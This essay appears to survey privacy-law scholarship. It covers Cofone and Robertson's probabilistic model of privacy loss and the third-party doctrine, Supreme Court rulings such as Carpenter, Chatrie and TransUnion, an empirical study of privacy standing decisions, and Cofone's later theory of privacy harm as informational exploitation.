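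Cofone and Robertson find neither of the usual reasons for strict liability in Abby's case. The economic reason applies when one party is best placed to control a risk, both by taking care and by doing less of the risky activity, but we don't want Abby to talk to people less. The moral reason applies to people who keep wild animals or set off fireworks, but there is nothing suspect about an ordinary conversation. A negligence rule would also fit the Fourth Amendment better, because the amendment prohibits "unreasonable" searches, and they count at least 28 cases in which the Supreme Court called reasonableness its touchstone.

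The analogy is odd because tort law applies strict liability to the person who injures someone else, so that he takes account of the harm he does to others. Abby injures nobody by confiding in Ben. She loses privacy, and the police take it. *Contributory negligence*, the old rule that a careless victim cannot recover from the person who injured her, is a closer parallel. It would also direct attention to how the police behaved, which the comparison with a factory leaves out. Cofone and Robertson ask whether the government's search was otherwise reasonable only after they have dealt with Abby's conduct. Their point about incentives still holds if Abby is treated as the victim. A rule that punishes all sharing gives people a reason to leave their phones at home, which is probably worse for society than requiring the police to ask a judge for a warrant.

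Cofone and Robertson would replace the doctrine with a test of *normal social interactions*. Abby is careless and loses her protection if she shares something in circumstances where people would normally pass it on, but she keeps her protection if she is careful and tells only her therapist. They reason that Abby knows the local norms and considers likely gossip when she decides to speak, so only unexpected disclosures impose a loss she had not already accepted. The idea goes back to Justice Harlan's dissent in *United States v. White* (1971). He thought that everyone runs the risk of a friend betraying them to the police, but that a friend secretly recording the conversation is not part of normal life. Carpenter would probably pass the test, since he would not have thought it normal for his carrier to give his location to others.

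One detail of the test fits the model poorly. Cofone and Robertson say Abby loses protection if Ben would normally repeat the information "either widely or to a single individual". If everybody knew that Ben tells his wife everything, Abby would lose her protection against the police, even though the police would know no more than before. Cofone and Robertson criticise the third-party doctrine for this same inference from one listener to all listeners. A test closer to the model would depend on whether people in Ben's position normally pass such information to the police.

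That change would also help with a larger problem. Cofone and Robertson complain that the third-party doctrine erodes privacy as more communication passes through intermediaries. Their own test could also erode privacy, though more slowly. They use norms to estimate how likely Ben is to repeat what he hears, so if apps routinely sell location data, a well-informed user should expect it and would count as careless for carrying a phone. They could answer that "normal" means what people accept, not what companies do. But people get used to such practices, and the test sets no minimum level of protection.

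The common law of privacy differs less sharply from the third-party doctrine than Cofone and Robertson suggest. They say that the plaintiffs in Nader, Dietemann and Shulman would all have lost under that doctrine. But the court in Nader, in a passage they quote, said that facts already known to others could hardly count as private, because a person who confides in a friend assumes the risk of betrayal.

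### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court ruled for Carpenter in June 2018, a month after the article appeared. It held that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of a phone's location records, and that it generally needs a warrant to do so. Cofone and Robertson had hoped the Court would abolish the third-party doctrine, but it kept Miller and Smith and declined to extend them. The Court reasoned that location records reveal far more than dialled numbers do, and that a phone user doesn't really "share" them because modern life is hardly possible without a phone. The second reason resembles Justice Marshall's dissent in Smith, which stressed that people have no practical choice about using a telephone. Cofone and Robertson had called his position insufficient because it doesn't say what counts as a choice.

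The Court left open whether police could obtain less than a week of data without a warrant, a question it answered in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police obtained a *geofence* warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

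The government argued that the police had not needed their warrant, because two hours of data was too little to be a search and Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Six justices rejected this. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, held that police conduct a search whenever they access a user's Location History, however short the period. Even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and officers can choose which hours they want from a database that covers everything.

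The model gives some support to this view of short periods. In Abby's example, the first of fifteen signals accounts for nearly two fifths of the privacy she loses to all fifteen. But Kagan did not rely on degrees of privacy. She said Fourth Amendment protection doesn't begin only once an intrusion goes too far. The legal threshold therefore depends less on the degree of intrusion than it did after Carpenter, which gives people more protection.

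Kagan's treatment of the third-party doctrine comes closer to a test of normal social interactions. Users do not give up their protection, she wrote, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". But she asks whether the user behaved ordinarily, while Cofone and Robertson ask whether the recipient would ordinarily pass the information on. Her question is safer for privacy, because a user who behaves normally keeps her protection even if companies start to sell more data. Kagan also refused to make protection depend on how many people use a feature. The government had stressed that only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History. She asked what percentage would be enough, and whether users would lose their rights if a popular feature went out of fashion. A court applying a test of normality would have to answer similar questions.

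Chatrie himself may gain nothing from the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment against him but left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and whether prosecutors can use the evidence anyway because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google has stored Location History on users' devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

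Miller remains good law, so the police still don't need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment to get someone's bank records. Justice Alito, who dissented in Chatrie, argued against extending Carpenter by asking why location data should have more protection than bank records, when card payments can also reveal visits to a psychiatrist or donations to a religious group. The model supports his comparison but suggests protecting bank records too, because a customer who lets her bank see her payments has lost no privacy to the police until they also see them.

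## TransUnion and Grindr: loss, harm and liability in Cofone's later work

In *Privacy Harms*, Abby knows how much each signal tells Ben about her. Three months later, in *Consumer Privacy in a Behavioral World*, Cofone and Robertson (2018) examined what happens when she doesn't know this.

Congress had just cancelled privacy rules that the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2016. The rules would have required internet service providers to get customers' explicit consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as location and browsing history. Providers can watch people more closely than any single website can because they see every site a customer visits, although encryption hides what she does there. Each visit reveals little, so the customer has to judge what thousands of visits reveal together.

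Most people judge this badly. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would record more days when over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller one would, because small samples vary more from the average, but most people said there would be no difference. Economists call this bias *non-belief in the law of large numbers*, and Stango and colleagues found it in 87% of a sample of 1,500 American adults.

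To add the bias to their model, Cofone and Robertson imagine two users, Tommy and Sam, who are identical except that Sam has the bias. A company observes N yes/no signals about each, such as whether he clicks on a link. If θ is his chance of clicking, the variance of the company's estimate is θ(1 − θ)/N, as Tommy understands. Sam thinks it is

θ(1 − θ)/N + V·(N − 1)/N

where V is uncertainty that he believes no amount of data can remove. Suppose θ is 0.5 and V is 0.05. After 100 signals the standard deviation of the company's estimate is 0.05, but Sam thinks it is 0.23. He also underestimates the effect of every new signal by a fifth, so he sells his data too cheaply and shares too much of it.

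Cofone and Robertson concede in a footnote that the result becomes uncertain if Sam also misjudges how much the company already knows, because he might then expect the company to learn a lot from each new signal. Their formula doesn't require this concession, because as long as Sam counts the signals correctly, he underestimates each one by the same proportion.

The bias could explain the *privacy paradox*, in which people say they value privacy but give it away for almost nothing. On this account, they do value privacy but misjudge what they are giving away. Cofone and Robertson do not test this explanation on actual privacy choices, and a mistake about hospital births is only indirect evidence for it.

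Asking for consent isn't enough either, because the bias will still lead a customer who has to opt in to misjudge what she is agreeing to. Cofone and Robertson would make companies explain how data combine. An app that collects location, for example, should tell users that it can work out when they are at home, at work or in a shop. Cofone and Robertson doubt that judges could fix the problem by cancelling unfair contracts. A judge would have to find out what the company already knew about each customer, would probably have the same bias, and could not undo what the company had learned.

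### Three questions for a court

Cofone's next work on the subject concerned people who sue after losing privacy. Federal courts disagreed about what such plaintiffs had to show for standing. Some accepted the violation of a privacy statute as enough, while others also wanted to see financial or reputational damage. Cofone, in *Privacy Standing* (2022), proposed that courts ask three questions instead:

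- Loss: did the plaintiff lose privacy?
- Harm: did that loss offend the values that privacy protects?
- Actionable injury: does tort law or a statute make the harm a legal wrong?

The question about loss comes from the 2018 model. According to Caprice Roberts, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell, Cofone again drew a wide bell curve and a narrow one, with the narrow curve representing the person in greater danger of a privacy injury. The question about harm is new. A judge answers it by considering values such as autonomy, dignity and intimacy, whereas in the 2018 model harm depended on how much Abby minds. To decide liability, the judge looks at precedents and statutes, which Cofone thinks amounts to asking what a reasonable person would accept.

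The Supreme Court had addressed standing a year earlier in a case against TransUnion, a credit reporting agency. TransUnion had placed alerts on people's credit files that wrongly identified them as potential terrorists. A class of 8,185 people sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute at issue in Spokeo. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, but the other 6,332 did not claim that anyone outside the company had seen the alerts on their files.

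In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), decided 5–4, the Supreme Court required a "close relationship" between the plaintiffs' harm and one that American courts have traditionally recognised. The 1,853 class members had standing because their harm resembled defamation. The other 6,332 did not, because the falsehoods about them had not been published, which Hua (2026) explains is a requirement for defamation in *How Close Is Close Enough*. In *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, Howe expected the ruling to reduce a $40 million verdict substantially.

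### A false label that nobody saw

The 2018 model supports the majority's result more than Cofone's criticism of the ruling suggests. Suppose Abby is one of the 6,332 class members, and Caroline is a car dealer who never sees Abby's file. Caroline's beliefs about Abby stay the same, so Abby has lost neither privacy nor reputation with Caroline.

TransUnion is an observer too. Suppose the alert raises its estimate of the chance that Abby is a terrorist from one in a million to one in a thousand. The standard deviation rises from 0.001 to 0.032, so Abby *gains* privacy, as Cameron did. If we measure TransUnion's error instead, Abby still loses no privacy, because the estimate has moved away from the truth. TransUnion also held plenty of accurate information about her, but the lawsuit was about the terrorist label.

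The claims of the 6,332 class members would probably fail at Cofone's first question. Those of the other 1,853 might fail there too, because a dealer who reads the label learns something false about them. Cofone and Robertson would call this harm reputational, much as the Court compared it to the harm from defamation.

A better argument for the 6,332 relies on risk. If there was a 20% chance that a lender would request Abby's file, she faced a 20% chance of being taken for a terrorist. Cofone compares privacy injuries to environmental torts, where the damage may also appear long after the event and be hard to trace to its cause. He argues that courts should recognise probabilistic privacy injuries as they recognise diffuse environmental ones. For Abby, however, the risk is mainly to her reputation.

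Cofone writes that the Court addressed standing, "albeit poorly". Zeide (2024), in *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*, reports that Cofone later used the case to show how the law ignores harms without material consequences. Cofone also draws on Justice Thomas's dissent to argue that courts should defer to Congress when it creates and defines rights. This is his strongest argument against the ruling, because Congress required credit agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy whether or not an error reveals anything about anyone. But the argument is about who decides what counts as an injury, and it doesn't depend on any loss of privacy. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, likewise accuse the Court of usurping legislative power.

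### Standing before and after TransUnion

Hua examined how much the ruling changed in practice. She searched a legal database for federal decisions from 2018 to 2024 on whether a privacy plaintiff had shown a concrete injury, and found 824 opinions and orders. She kept the 579 that concerned information privacy, included a claim under a statute and had not been overturned, then read and coded each one. If a court let only some of the claims or plaintiffs proceed, she counted the case as a success.

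Plaintiffs succeeded in 63.4% of cases before TransUnion and 56.9% after it. In samples of this size, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The results for particular statutes changed much more. The third row below is calculated from Hua's counts and is approximate because some cases involve several statutes.

| Cases | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.4% of 224 | 56.9% of 355 |
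| With a Fair Debt Collection Practices Act claim | 71.9% of 32 | 24.5% of 98 |
| Without such a claim | about 62% of 192 | about 69% of 257 |
| With a Fair Credit Reporting Act claim | 46.8% of 62 | 60.0% of 35 |
| With a Telephone Consumer Protection Act claim | 78.6% of 56 | 89.2% of 37 |

The overall decline therefore seems to come from debt collection cases, which became more common and much less successful. In one of them, *Hunstein* (2022), a collector sent a debtor's personal information to an outside vendor. The Eleventh Circuit compared this to public disclosure of private facts and denied standing because the information was unlikely to reach the public. Under the 2018 model, the debtor lost privacy to the vendor whether or not the public found out. The claim might still fail on Cofone's question about harm if the vendor used the information only to do its job.

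*Hunstein* required the plaintiff's injury to match every element of the older tort. Other circuits rejected this test as too strict, but plaintiffs did not necessarily do better there. Their success rate rose from 53% to 62% in the Eleventh Circuit and fell from 100% (7 of 7 cases) to 42% (15 of 36) in the Second Circuit, which takes the looser approach.

The national rate fell to 47% in 2022 and recovered to 63% in 2024. Hua suggests that lawyers may have learned to write better complaints. They may also have stopped bringing weak cases to federal court, which a study of decided cases cannot detect.

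### From disliking a loss to being exploited

Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023) applies the distinction between loss and harm to the data economy. The fallacy of the title is claiming to value privacy for its own sake while legally protecting people only against the tangible consequences of losing it.

The book keeps the 2018 idea that privacy loss is probabilistic and gradual. In one example, Google improves its estimate of what a traveller would pay for a flight. Suppose the standard deviation of that estimate falls from $150 to $100. The traveller has lost privacy even if she never finds out and pays the same fare. If the airline uses the estimate to charge her more, the extra cost is a consequential harm.

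Cofone still relied on this idea in *Certifying Privacy Class Actions* (2024), which proposes grouping plaintiffs by their "opacity loss", a concept tied to the probabilistic knowledge that a third party gains about them. This could help a court separate people whose files went to a lender from people whose files did not. But a loss also depends on what the observer already knew, so two people whose data leaked together may have lost different amounts of privacy.

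The meaning of harm changes much more. In 2018, harm was the drop in Abby's utility when someone learned about her. In the book, as quoted by Zeide, harm is the wrong of producing "unjustified privacy losses for others for private gain", which Cofone calls *informational exploitation*. To identify it, he looks at who is involved, what kind of information they handle, and how they collect, process or share it. He compares privacy harm to battery, which wrongs someone by violating their autonomy, whether or not it leaves bruises.

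Cofone's example of exploitation is Grindr, a dating app for gay men and other LGBTQ people, which shared users' HIV status and sexual orientation with third parties. Suppose an outside company thought there was a 10% chance that a given user had HIV, and Grindr's data then showed whether the user did. The standard deviation falls from 0.3 to zero whether the user is positive or negative, so the loss of privacy is the same in both cases. In the 2018 model, any difference in harm depends on how much each user minds. In the book, Cofone instead attributes the harm to Grindr profiting from its position at the expense of its users' autonomy and of safe spaces for a marginalised community.

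The new definition reverses some earlier results. A Grindr user who says he has nothing to hide suffers no harm in the 2018 model, but Grindr may still have exploited him. A tax evader who hates his bank reporting his interest income was harmed in the 2018 sense. Under the new definition he still loses privacy, but he suffers no privacy harm if the report is justified.

The definition fits companies better than individuals. A Peeping Tom makes no profit from what he sees, but his victim has one of the clearest privacy claims. Cofone would have to count the man's gratification as private gain or leave such cases to the older torts.

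### Who pays, and how much

Cofone proposes separate liability for the two kinds of harm. For consequential harms such as financial loss or discrimination, he wants strict liability, so a company would pay however careful it had been. He draws on environmental law and product liability, where the company also controls how likely and how serious the damage is, while the victims can do little to avoid it. Cofone and Robertson had found that this economic argument for strict liability did not apply to Abby when she confides in a friend. It fits a company much better, since we may well want the company to collect less data.

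People could sue over the exploitation itself as a privacy harm, even if they suffered no other harm. A court would still have to find the loss unjustified, so a company would not pay for every inference it draws. In *Pervasive Data Harms*, a chapter of the book, Cofone (2023) argues that compensating only financial and physical damage is not enough, and that liability should make companies bear the risks they create.

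The court also has to choose an amount. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, suggests two ways. The first is to treat exploitation as an injury to dignity, which suits continental Europe. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights has awarded an average of €16,000 for non-financial harm in about two thirds of the cases where it found a privacy violation. The second is to ask how much distress a reasonable person would have suffered, which suits common-law countries, where some courts have awarded as much as $100,000 for emotional distress.

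At €16,000 each, a million users would receive €16 billion, which may be why the book suggests capping statutory damages. Neither method uses the amount of privacy lost. A court could vary an award according to how much the company learned, but the model's standard deviation does not convert into a sum of money.

In the same essay, Cofone applies the distinction to AI. An insurer could use data from wearable devices to infer health risks and raise premiums for a whole demographic group, even if nobody leaks any individual's records. He also considers constant monitoring at work. Employees lose privacy under any surveillance, but they suffer privacy harm when it is exploitative. Whether they also suffer material damage is a separate question.

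### Schools, invisible exclusion and the case for not requiring harm

Zeide, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, welcomes the separation of loss from harm but doubts that courts can apply it when privacy values conflict. For example, schools monitor what students read and write to prevent suicide and violence, which may save lives but may also discourage students from exploring ideas. Cofone had pointed out that judges already use vague standards such as "reasonable" and "highly offensive". Zeide replies that he is asking more of judges, because they would have to choose between contested values. In his 2025 essay, Cofone concedes that civil liability gives courts some power over these choices and that this could have significant drawbacks, depending on the political context.

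A school that monitors students also doesn't fit the definition of exploitation, since it isn't doing so for profit. Under a literal reading of the definition, there is no privacy harm even if the school reads every message, though the company that sells it the software may be making money. Zeide (2026) raises the same problem for healthcare in *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, an essay in a special issue of *Lex Electronica* about Cofone's book. Cofone could drop the requirement of private gain, but he would then need another way to tell a wrongful loss from a justified one.

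Zeide's objection about hidden exclusion concerns liability. If an algorithm decides that Abby is a poor prospect and never shows her a job advertisement, the 2018 model can describe her loss, but she doesn't know that she has anything to sue over. Zeide concludes that the law may need stronger measures to prevent such harm. Cofone's proposal does include regulators who would set standards for data collection and design. He argues that combining regulation with private lawsuits is better than either alone, and that public penalties avoid the need to price each victim's harm.

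Citron and Solove (2022), in an article also called *Privacy Harms*, divide privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Cofone would call several of these consequential harms. Their list is easier for a judge to use, since it connects each complaint to an injury that people already recognise, and it would cover the false label in TransUnion without requiring anyone to have learned a true fact. But it doesn't measure how much privacy someone has lost.

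They also argue that in many cases courts should not require harm. Some statutes set a minimum payment, such as $100 for a wilful violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so that private lawsuits can supplement the work of regulators with few resources. If a lawsuit is meant to deter companies from breaking the law, the size of one plaintiff's injury matters little. Without a harm requirement, all 8,185 people in TransUnion could have sued, and the courts would not have had to decide whether the 6,332 had lost any privacy.

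Federal courts cannot adopt this approach while TransUnion stands, because the Supreme Court based the requirement of concrete harm on the Constitution. Cofone tries to satisfy that requirement with his three questions. State courts generally don't require standing, so plaintiffs can often take federal claims there. But some states have begun to restrict standing too, and Flaherty and Ogren warn that this leaves valid federal claims with no court to hear them. They argue that state courts must take these cases under the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law binding on the states.
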